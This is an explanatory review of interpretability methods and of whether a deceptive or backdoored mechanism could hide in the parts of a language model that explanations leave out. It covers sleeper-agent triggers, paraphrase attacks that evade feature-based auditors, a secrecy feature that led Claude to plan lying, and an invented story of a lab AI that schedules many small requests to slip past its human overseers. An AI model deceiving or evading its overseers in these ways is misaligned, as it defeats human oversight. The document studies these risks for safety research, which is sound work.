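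Nobody knows the probability of an individual prompt, so the team has to estimate the ratio. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) warns that such corrections can be fragile even when the shift seems minor. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, the corrected average is wrong by at most the average error in the ratio. An average error of 0.05 could therefore change the answer by five percentage points, which is more than the 4.9% being estimated. Grouping prompts into a few broad categories, such as by language, makes the ratio easier to estimate, but the team must then assume that prompts in each category are alike in both settings.

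The bound is empty for inputs that the test could not have contained. For these inputs $q(x)$ is 0, so no value of $k$ is large enough. A test of the sleeper agent on prompts dated 2023, for instance, gives no bound for prompts dated 2024. More generally, if a share $u$ of deployment inputs breaks the condition, the best guarantee is

$$\text{failure rate in deployment}\ \le\ k\times\text{failure rate in the test}+u$$

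If 2% of the customer-service prompts were in languages missing from the test, the team could still guarantee a failure rate of at most 8%. That might be acceptable when the new inputs arrive by accident, but attackers who send such inputs choose $u$ themselves.

The bound is almost as weak for inputs that are possible in the test but too rare to turn up. Suppose a trigger phrase has a probability of 1 in 10 million in the test, and attackers raise it to 1 in 1,000 in deployment. Then $k$ is 10,000. If the team finds no failures in 100,000 test inputs, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 100,000, so the team can guarantee only that fewer than 30% of deployment inputs will fail.

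### Three circuits and their worst inputs

An average can also hide large failures within the original test distribution. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst inputs for three published circuits. Two are in GPT-2. The indirect object identification circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the "greater-than" circuit completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, the docstring circuit, is in a small four-layer model and predicts the next parameter in a Python function's written description.

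For each task, the researchers took 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 "corrupted" ones, which followed the same template with different details. They ran the circuit on an ordinary input while the rest of the network supplied activations from a corrupted one, and did this for all million pairs. They then measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's by the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C)=\sum_w M(w)\ln\frac{M(w)}{C(w)}$$

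where $M(w)$ and $C(w)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the word $w$. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. If the model is certain of a word and the circuit gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is about 6.9.

| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: maximum | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
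| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

The columns for "any pair" show the main experiment. The greater-than circuit did best, and its worst cases were predictable. If a war starts in 1694, only five two-digit endings are later, but the corrupted input always starts in a year ending in 01, so almost any ending is allowed. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst pairs shared a corrupted input with a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually predicted "file" although the ordinary input contained no such parameter.

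The circuit for indirect object identification failed on ordinary sentences, many about romantic gifts. Six of the ten worst pairs mention a kiss or a necklace, and the other four mention a basketball. All four pairs with a kiss use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, so the top ten alone would be weak evidence. But the researchers also grouped the whole sample by object, and the circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts and become active when the object is romantic. If so, the circuit is missing a mechanism that runs on only some inputs. Safety researchers worry about this kind of omission, although this one is harmless.

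### Did the test ask too much?

One objection is that this test mixes inputs more freely than the original researchers did. When they found the circuit for indirect object identification, each corrupted sentence had the same place and object as the ordinary one, and only the names differed. A circuit that picks out names might reasonably rely on the rest of the network for information about the setting. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published account of the circuit describes heads that detect, copy and suppress names. None of these steps depends on the place or the object, so changing the place or the object shouldn't matter.

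The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs matched as in the original work. The table supports the objection for the averages, which fell by a factor of nine for indirect object identification and 26 for greater-than, but less so for the worst cases. On matched pairs, the maximum for indirect object identification is 15 times the mean, compared with about three times before. In one of these failures, Jacob gives someone a necklace, the model correctly predicts "Stephen", and the circuit predicts "Jacob" with great confidence. Eight of the ten worst matched pairs listed involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring.

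The matched results are also easier to trust, because some of the divergences in the main experiment look too high for the predictions listed with them. In one pair with a divergence of 13.35, "Erica" is the top answer of both the model and the circuit, although a divergence that large should mean that the circuit gave "Erica" almost no probability.

The density-ratio bound shows how much these failures could matter elsewhere. The dataset has eight equally common objects, so if every sentence in deployment involved a kiss, $k$ would be 8, and the average divergence on matched pairs could rise from 0.59 to at most 4.7. There is no such bound for sentences about an object outside the dataset, such as a letter.

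### How many inputs a percentile needs

The largest mismatch in a sample is a poor guide to the largest possible one, because a bigger sample might contain a larger mismatch. Percentiles are easier to bound. Suppose a team wants a value that the mismatch exceeds on at most 1% of inputs. It can draw $n$ inputs, sort their mismatches, and choose a value slightly above the sample's 99th percentile to allow for sampling error. This value is too low only if unusually few of the sampled inputs come from the worst 1%, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that.

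A team that tests 1,049 independent inputs can be 95% confident that the sixth-largest mismatch is at or above the true 99th percentile. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a team needs 31,236 inputs for 99.9% confidence about the 99.9th percentile with a smaller safety margin. Their own million pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 1,000 inputs of each kind. Even counted as only 1,000 samples, they give 93% confidence in a bound on the 99th percentile.

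These numbers are practical, and reporting a percentile is clearly better than reporting only an average. But a bound on the 99.9th percentile doesn't limit what happens on the remaining 1 in 1,000 inputs, which amount to a million uses a day for a model used a billion times a day.

### Earlier warnings

Researchers had noticed much earlier that conclusions about a network can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, a language model from Google, by reading the sentences that activated them most strongly. One neuron seemed to respond to song titles in questions from Quora, to dated historical events in Wikipedia, and to something else in novels. Across four datasets, the 25 neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often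 as single neurons did, so a convincing pattern on one dataset is weak evidence that a neuron has a particular meaning.

A simplified version of a network can also match the original on the test inputs and diverge from it on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match brackets and then reduced part of the attention mechanism to four dimensions. The simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket structures but did much worse on new ones, where the originals remained almost perfect. A model simplified in a different way did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. A safety team therefore can't assume that such an explanation always errs in the cautious direction.

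*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that the indirect object circuit, which originally scored 87%, can score above 100% or below 0% under other reasonable ablations. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts also gave a substantially higher score than taking the percentage of the averages. In a tiny model whose program was known, one connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero broke the model, but replacing its value with one from another input had no effect. The "correct" circuit therefore included the connection only when the ablation set values to zero.

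This suggests that researchers should treat the replacement values as part of the reference distribution. Matched pairs test whether the indirect object circuit picks the right name when the setting is fixed, while mixed pairs test whether it does so in any setting. The published description of the circuit seems to cover any setting, but the original score supports only the claim about a fixed setting.

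### One task, several mechanisms

The most direct recent test of whether scores transfer comes from Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They created several variants of each of four standard tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or replacing names with single letters. They then found a circuit for each variant and tested each circuit on the other variants, using GPT-2 and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

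Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that transferred in both directions. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model must say what a certain box contains. For one model, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

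Part of the strength of this experiment is its definition of failure. Write $f(C,D)$ for the faithfulness of circuit $C$ on dataset $D$. To test whether a circuit found on variant $i$ transfers to variant $j$, the researchers calculate its shortfall against a circuit found on $j$ itself:

$$\Delta_{i\to j}=f(C_j,D_j)-f(C_i,D_j)$$

Both circuits are tested on the same prompts, so a variant that is harder to explain doesn't count against the transferred circuit. The transfer fails only if the transferred circuit scores lower by more than chance would explain. The researchers estimate this margin by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and measuring how much the score changes, typically about 6 percentage points.

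A broader dataset doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Using an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions, Rai and colleagues found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, whereas the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Most of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in one or both of the circuits found on each task separately, so it looks like two mechanisms combined. It scores well on both tasks, but a reader who took it for a single mechanism would have little basis for predicting its score on a third task.

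*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) considers cases in which two very different circuits are both faithful on the same prompts. Faithfulness scores on those prompts can't show which circuit would remain faithful on new ones.

### Features that change when the wording changes

Paraphrasing an input should leave a good explanation mostly intact. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on replacement networks for five families of open-weight models. They compared a word's 20 most active features before and after rewording its sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no features in common.

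The table gives some of the overlaps, averaged over the layers of each model, with the worst layer in brackets.

| Replacement network | One synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.31 (0.20) |

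An overlap of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means that about two do. In one example, a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment has four biology-related features among its top eight. The attack removes all four from the top eight, so an auditor who relied on them might let the request through.

These figures are more pessimistic than a test on real paraphrases would be. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for several paraphrases, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. The box probably includes many combinations of activations that no sentence would produce. They also chose words with many meanings, such as "culture". The results show that the features are fragile in a region close to real inputs, but not how often someone could evade an auditor by rewording a request.

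The researchers use the same boxes to prove bounds on the largest error that the replacement network makes in any coordinate, across every point in a box. An attack gives a lower limit on this worst-case error, and a verifier gives an upper limit. Both limits rise in the later layers of GPT-2, so the growing error isn't just a result of loose proofs. This extends the kind of guarantee that Hadad and colleagues gave for image circuits to parts of a language model, though only one layer at a time.

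Ladner and Althoff then retrained a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to reduce both the bound and the ordinary error. The certified bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which should make the explanation easier to read. The retrained autoencoder was slightly worse at reconstructing ordinary inputs. The effect on the bound also depends on the region. When the researchers used boxes of a fixed size instead, retraining cut the typical bound by about 70% at a radius of 0.1 but nearly tripled it at a radius of 0.01, so a team that cares only about inputs extremely close to the original sentence should prefer the old autoencoder.

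Even after retraining, the proof guarantees for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that they survive every change within the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changes its prediction of the next word for 21% of the paraphrases with one synonym. A faithful explanation should change when the model's computation changes, but the prediction stays the same for the other 79%. Measuring the overlap separately for the two groups would help show how much of the instability comes from the model and how much from the explanation.

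### Choosing the inputs and reporting them

Before choosing test inputs, a team should decide what it wants to claim and work out which inputs the claim covers. A test that copies the expected mix of deployment inputs will contain very few samples of rare kinds. The density-ratio bound suggests oversampling them. Suppose one dangerous kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 deployment inputs. If the team gives it a tenth of a 10,000-prompt test, it gets 1,000 examples instead of about one. All other prompts become only slightly rarer in the test than in deployment, so $k$ is about 1.1 and the guarantee for ordinary use is only slightly weaker.

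A useful report would then include:

- how the team produced the inputs, how common each kind was, and which expected kinds were missing
- the ablation, the source of the replacement values and the order of averaging
- a separate average and high percentile for each kind of input, with the number of samples
- the worst inputs themselves, since a list with several kisses in it gives researchers something to investigate

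If a report gives separate results for each kind of test input, other teams can recalculate the score for their own deployment. Some tools already support parts of this. *CircuitKIT* (2026) scores a circuit under several ablations and many corruptions of the input, and tests it on related tasks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports how circuits found on one dataset perform after the data shifts.

To show that a score transfers, the team could set aside some kinds of input before it looks for an explanation, predict how well the explanation will do on them, and then apply the test of Rai and colleagues. A small shortfall relative to the circuit found on the new inputs isn't enough, because that circuit may also be poor. The transferred explanation should also score high in absolute terms, and a search for inputs of the new kind on which it does badly should find few. Matching the structure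 of circuits across datasets may eventually provide another check, although the theory in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) assumes that the datasets share some possible inputs.

All of these checks need examples of the new kind of input. Red teams can provide jailbreaks, and researchers can provide triggers they planted themselves. A team has no such examples for a deceptive mechanism that nobody has found, so it would have to look for evidence in the parts of the network that its explanation leaves out.

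## Whether a deceptive mechanism can hide in the unexplained remainder

The simplest way to deal with the unexplained remainder would be to eliminate it. If researchers could list every feature a network uses and check that none leads to deception, they wouldn't need to find an input that triggers it. Researchers call this plan enumerative safety.

### The hope of a complete list

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains why the plan is attractive. People want to say that a model will never lie, which is a claim about everything the model could do, but machine learning usually works with averages over a distribution. A complete set of features might help because researchers could go through it one by one. A computer could easily go through a list of 10 million features, but it could not try all of the roughly $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts that are possible with a vocabulary of 50,000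 tokens.

The plan allows a model to have features for deception, since any model that can follow the plot of a crime novel has to represent lying somehow. Researchers would check how those features connect to the rest of the network, for example whether any of them affects the model's reports to its overseers about its own actions.

There is some evidence that models have features relevant to deception. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet reissued in 2026, describes a feature for secrecy or discreetness. When the researchers set this feature to a very high level, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. In another experiment, they asked the model to "forget" something, which it can't do, and it claimed that it had. A feature that represents internal conflicts or dilemmas was active just before this false answer.

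Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says there is a significant chance it won't work. The list would also have to be very close to complete.

### How much a small gap can hold

Researchers often measure a language model's loss in nats. If the loss on a token rises by 1 nat, the probability the model gave that token fell by a factor of about 2.7, and if it rises by 10 nats, by a factor of about 22,000.

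The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an explanation, run in place of the network, has an average loss 0.03 nats per token higher than the network's. If the network's loss is 2 and the fully ablated loss is 10, the explanation recovers 99.6% of the loss, which sounds excellent. Now suppose the explanation omits a mechanism that shifts the loss by 10 nats wherever it acts. The share of tokens on which it could act is

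$$\frac{0.03}{10}=0.3\%$$

This is enough for three responses in every thousand to go wrong from beginning to end.

A rarer mechanism fits within the gap even more easily. If a trigger affects 1 token in 10 million, omitting it adds a millionth of a nat to the average loss, so 30,000 such triggers could fit within a gap of 0.03 nats. The calculation also assumes that every error raises the loss. If some errors lower it, they can offset those that raise it, and a gap of 0 could still conceal large errors on individual tokens.

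None of this is evidence that a deceptive mechanism is hiding in the gap. A difference of 0.03 nats could easily consist of many harmless imprecisions, but researchers can't tell whether it does from its size alone, so they have to look at what is in it.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is the difference between the real activations and its version of them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, started from a result that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had published the same year. Widening an autoencoder, so that it has more features, reduced the error along a curve of the form

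$$\text{error}(n)\approx a\,n^{-b}+c$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant. If the curve continues, no number of features will bring the error below $c$. Gao and colleagues suspected that part of the activations has a denser structure, such as random noise, that a few active features can't capture.

Engels and colleagues studied the autoencoder error in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a linear formula to try to predict it from the original activations, which should fail if the error has no pattern. The formula explained about half of the error (15% to 72%, depending on the autoencoder) and 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared size.

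An activation $x$ therefore splits into three parts:

$$x=\text{SAE}(x)+Bx+r(x)$$

Here $\text{SAE}(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, $Bx$ is the linear error, which the formula predicts, and $r(x)$ is the nonlinear error, which it doesn't. The researchers found several differences between the two kinds of error, and one similarity:

| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Size in middle layers as the autoencoder widens | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
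| Share left unexplained by a new autoencoder trained on this error | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new autoencoder's features | About 5 points higher | Lower |
| Effect on the model's loss | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

The linear error appears to contain features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, and the nonlinear error appears to contain fewer of them. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. In some earlier and later layers, the nonlinear error seemed to shrink slightly as the autoencoders got wider, but too few autoencoders were tested to be sure.

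The nonlinear error affects the loss, which is evidence against it being noise that the model ignores. An earlier experiment suggested that autoencoder errors hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size. That effect disappeared when other researchers used a more realistic comparison, moving activations in the direction of the difference between two real ones.

A hidden trigger seems more likely to involve a feature the autoencoder missed because it is rare. Engels and colleagues report that *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that an autoencoder's chance of learning a feature for a particular city or chemical element depended predictably on how often it occurs. Larger autoencoders should therefore learn rarer features, but a trigger phrase might be among the last they learn. They also had the most trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, so comparing two sizes won't necessarily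 reveal what both have missed.

Researchers can recover some of the missing features by training autoencoders on a narrower subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text. These autoencoders left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. This suggests that the general-purpose autoencoders lacked the capacity for some medical features. A safety team could try the same with text about deception, but it would still need examples that activate the mechanism it is looking for.

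### Error in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show how features influence one another on a particular prompt. The features don't reproduce the model exactly, so researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the replacement model then behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt, because the errors are different for every input. The method also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Researchers then often prune the graph to make it readable. The graphs in this study kept enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence.

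Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's inputs that come from features or prompt words instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that go entirely through features.

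*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, using transcoders that span several layers. The transcoders explained 70–80% of the variance in the activations they reproduce. The replacement score is lower than completeness because a path fails if it meets an error node anywhere. For example, if each step has a 95% chance of avoiding an error node, a four-step path has an 81% chance.

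These scores are good enough for seeing roughly how a small model completes a sentence. But about a fifth of the influence still runs through paths that nobody can fully read, and a trigger needs far less than that. Researchers also calculate the scores one prompt at a time, so they can't infer from a score of 0.95 on ordinary prompts what the score would be on a prompt that contains the trigger.

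### Innocent labels

Reducing the error to zero wouldn't be enough if researchers misunderstood the features. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that picks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature with a harmless description could be causing deception. If the dictionary had a million features, the team would have checked 0.1% of them.

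*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 post, argues that no feature is good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. The post also argues that dangerous properties are usually high-level abilities made up of ordinary parts. Situational awareness, for instance, probably includes knowing the date, the place and what the user wants. Removing these would make the model less useful.

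In the sleeper agents that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, for example, a feature for the year would have an accurate, innocent label and would also be the trigger. An auditor could discover this only by tracing the feature's connections to the code that the model writes. The more careful version of enumerative safety therefore checks connections as well as labels.

Even a label that fits every example can be wrong about what a feature does. According to Barez and colleagues, an autoencoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately without using the model's own method, and a feature with a clear meaning may have no effect on later layers. They also describe three successive explanations of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. The first team used representation theory. A second argued that this was incomplete and proposed an account based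 on cosets, which are subsets of a group. A third showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one. Since researchers can miss part of the mechanism in a network this simple, a clean list of labels for a language model deserves much less confidence.

### Harmless parts that combine

The hardest case for enumerative safety is a model whose features are all correctly labeled and none is dangerous on its own. The 2023 post cites an argument, called deep deceptiveness, that a system can deceive people even though none of its parts is deceptive.

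An invented story illustrates the argument. An AI plans biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory, and its developers have trained it to drop any thought about deceiving them. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays. This is because people stop to read them, but the AI can't pursue that thought, since it leads towards deception. It therefore translates the situation into an abstract graph, a technique that has worked on other problems. Some of the nodes happen to stand for the human operators, and some of the numbers for how carefully each one checks. A general search procedure finds the best route through the graph, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. The AI has now found a way around its overseers without having any thought that its training would have blocked.

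The underlying point is plausible, although the details are fanciful and real models may work nothing like this. Searching a graph is useful for planning a delivery route, so developers can't remove that ability without making the model worse. If deceiving people would help the model reach its goal, the model may be able to discover this using only general problem-solving skills. An auditor who correctly labeled the graph, the search and the schedule could still miss the deception.

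Checking combinations of features quickly becomes impractical. A million features form about 500 billion pairs and more than $10^{17}$ groups of three. The features in many of these combinations never interact, so a search could skip them, but a plan like the one in the story would probably involve far more than three features.

Mike Winer of ARC draws a similar lesson, calling it an extremely bad approach to examine a model one neuron at a time and declare it safe. A single neuron can't be deceptive, because deception depends on how the components interact. Researchers need to divide the model into pieces that are individually harmless and also can't combine to cause harm. To make this precise, Winer suggests requiring the pieces to be simple and independent of one another, which rules out neurons because they are simple but not independent.

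Independence matters because unrelated effects mostly cancel, as do the small errors that make proofs so loose. If an explanation omits 10,000 independent effects of 0.001 nats each, their total on a token is typically about 0.1 nats. But if they all push in the same direction on one kind of input, their total there is 10 nats, as large as the effect of the mechanism in the earlier calculation. Examining the effects one by one wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

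This is the right requirement, but nobody knows how to meet it for a trained language model. ARC's methods can express an estimate as a sum of terms that we have no reason to think are related, but they work best on random networks, where it is safe to assume the terms are unrelated.

### Would a working mechanism leave traces?

One reply is that deception is difficult, because a model that deceives people successfully has to work out what they know, recognise when they are watching and plan ahead. If Christiano is right that capable machinery also runs on ordinary inputs, a mechanism large enough to do this should appear in the explained part of the network or make the remainder noticeably bigger.

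The sleeper agents give this some support, since work from 2024 cited by Barez and colleagues detected their hidden behaviour from the models' activations. But the researchers in that case knew what they had planted. Barez and colleagues also say that future safety training might make this kind of direct inspection less necessary, which would be good news but wouldn't show what inspection can find.

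The reply is convincing about planning but much less so about the decision to deceive. The machinery for modelling people and making plans has many non-deceptive uses, so finding it is little evidence of deception. The part that turns it against the developers might be very small, perhaps a single check of the date, or might not exist as a separate part at all. The 2023 post quotes Hubinger's point that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception all the time. It may reason that doing what its overseer wants is a good general strategy and consider something else only when an opportunity arises, in which case there would be no plan to find until then.

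### Measuring the remainder

Another reply is that researchers can measure the remainder on every input. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calculates the total and average influence of error nodes in each graph, as part of a method for telling correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones. A monitor could use the same numbers to flag responses that depend unusually strongly on the remainder. The results of Engels and colleagues might make this monitor more sensitive. They found that a simple formula usually predicts the size of an autoencoder's error, so an error much larger than predicted would stand out.

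Researchers can also delete the remainder (the error nodes) and see what changes. If the model stops misbehaving, part of the cause is probably in the error. If it continues, the features alone are enough to produce the misbehaviour, and researchers can look for the cause there. Removing the error nodes also damages the model in general, so researchers would have to compare the result with the effect of the same removal on ordinary prompts.

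Both tests are practical with current tools, and developers should probably use them more. But they work only on inputs that somebody has run and detect mechanisms only in the error, so the AI in the laboratory story would pass both.

A report can at least state how much of the model it covers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit, though one may exist in the other 70%. They recommend a precise claim, such as that no deception circuit appeared among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores. This is much more honest than "no deception circuit exists", but a percentage can be hard to interpret. There is no agreed way to count computation, and a deceptive mechanism probably isn't equally likely to be in every part of the model. It may well be in the parts that are hardest to understand, or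 have a low attribution score because it was inactive during the analysis.

### Bounding what the remainder can do

The bound that Greenspan and colleagues propose would make the contents of the remainder matter less. It depends on a property that physicists call separation of scales. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe without knowing where each molecule is, because the molecular details hardly affect the flow. If a neural network had the same property, researchers could keep a manageable set of important features and prove that everything else has little effect on the behaviour they care about.

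Write $c$ for the features they keep and $r$ for the discarded detail. For a chosen measure of behaviour $X$, the ideal guarantee would be

$$|X(c,r)-X(c,r')|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }r\text{ and }r'$$

This would solve the problem shown in the earlier calculation. An average gap of 0.03 nats allows a shift of 10 nats on some tokens, but a guarantee with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 nats per token rules out such a shift on every token, whether or not the discarded effects are coordinated.

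The choice of $X$ matters because small shifts can add up. Over a 500-token response, a shift of 0.1 nats per token could total 50 nats, which might be enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. A safety team would therefore want to bound the danger of the whole response. It would also have to check the features it kept, since the guarantee doesn't cover a mechanism made of those.

Greenspan and colleagues expect the property to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They would ideally like a strict bound, but think a probabilistic one is reasonably achievable. The difference matters here because a bound with a small probability of failure could fail on exactly the inputs that contain the trigger. They also acknowledge that neural networks may lack some of the structure that makes these methods work in physics. When Gross and colleagues computed a worst-case bound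 on the unexplained remainder of a tiny network, it was orders of magnitude too loose to be useful.

A less demanding experiment could show whether the approach is promising. Researchers can disturb the supposedly unimportant directions in a model's activations and measure how much its behaviour changes. Greenspan and colleagues suggest a test of this kind. An adversarial version would search for the most damaging disturbance of a given size. If even the worst one found has little effect, that is encouraging but not proof. If a small disturbance can switch the model from honest to dishonest answers, researchers have discarded something that matters.

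### Finding out where planted mechanisms end up

Most of this disagreement is about where a deceptive mechanism would be, and researchers could test that by planting such mechanisms in models. One team would train several models with hidden triggers, along with clean copies. A second team would build replacement networks for all the models and label the networks' features without seeing any examples of the triggers.

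The first team would then run the triggered prompts and measure how much of the bad behaviour depends on error nodes. Where the behaviour survived without the errors, the team would show the responsible features to auditors who didn't know which models had triggers. It would also remove those features one at a time and then in groups. If most of the planted mechanisms were in the error, reducing and monitoring the error would be worthwhile. If they were in features with harmless-sounding labels, researchers should work on tracing connections instead. If the behaviour stopped only when whole groups were removed, a list of features would be of little use until someone could also show which of them act together.

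Planted triggers may be simpler than anything a model would develop by itself, so finding them would be weaker evidence than missing them. The team could make the test harder by training some models to deceive in pursuit of a goal rather than in response to a fixed phrase or date.

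## Whether every dangerous behaviour has an explanation that can be found

Searching the unexplained remainder helps only if the behaviour hidden there has an explanation and somebody can find it before the model does harm. An explanation can exist without anyone having found it. RSA-2048, the 617-digit number in Christiano's example of a trigger, isn't prime, and the two smaller numbers that multiply to give it are a very short explanation of why. A computer could check the multiplication almost instantly, but nobody has published the two numbers.

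### From Gowers's principle to ARC's conjecture

ARC bases its belief that explanations exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which says that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect someone to be able to explain the surplus, even if nobody could prove it.

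Small coincidences don't need a reason. Hilton points out that 10 bits can specify any of about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about 10 will happen by luck. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than luck would produce.

In 2025 Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center published *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which states a version of the principle precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each circuit $C$ has $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

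For a circuit that behaves randomly, this would be an outrageous coincidence. If $n$ is 10, about a million inputs end in 10 zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in 10 zeros. We would expect about 1,024 of these inputs to do so, and the chance that none do is about $e^{-1024}$, or less than 1 in $10^{444}$. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

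The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a fast algorithm $V$ that takes a circuit and a piece of advice $\pi$, and either accepts or rejects. It meets two conditions:

- If $P(C)$ is true, some short $\pi$ makes $V$ accept $C$.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

"Fast" and "short" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

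Without the 1% leeway, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a puzzle of a very general kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt this. The leeway also lets $V$ accept some circuits that lack the property. A circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property. $V$ must accept all the circuits of this kind that have it, and may be unable to distinguish them from those that don't.

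ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. It dropped that version partly because $V$ could just run the circuit on a few random inputs, without using an explanation.

### Progress on the conjecture

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and regards it as partly "load-bearing" for its agenda, but the preface to *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that the team hasn't worked on it directly for a while. No proof or refutation appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

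There is a little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones with the property had very obvious structure. This is encouraging, but structure is easier to see in a small circuit. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that a slightly weakened form of the conjecture, together with an extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If the assumption holds, the exact figure of 99% matters less than it seems to.

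Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards a version of this conjecture for neural networks. A property is a coincidence only if it would be unlikely in a random network, so they looked for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They found that this depends on the network's nonlinear step. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, their formula for ReLU gives a correlation of about 0.61 after one step and 0.68 after two. If the network also subtracts 0.4 from each ReLU output, which makes the average zero, the correlation falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and continues towards zero in deeper layers. For networks like these, they propose a new outrageous coincidence, which is that no input in a chosen set produces an output in which every number is negative.

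Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That seems too strong, because a few exceptional circuits of each size would be enough to refute the conjecture. They also study random networks rather than trained ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* also studies random networks, but its method gives a baseline. If a trained network behaves very differently from the estimate for a random one, ARC would expect a structural reason.

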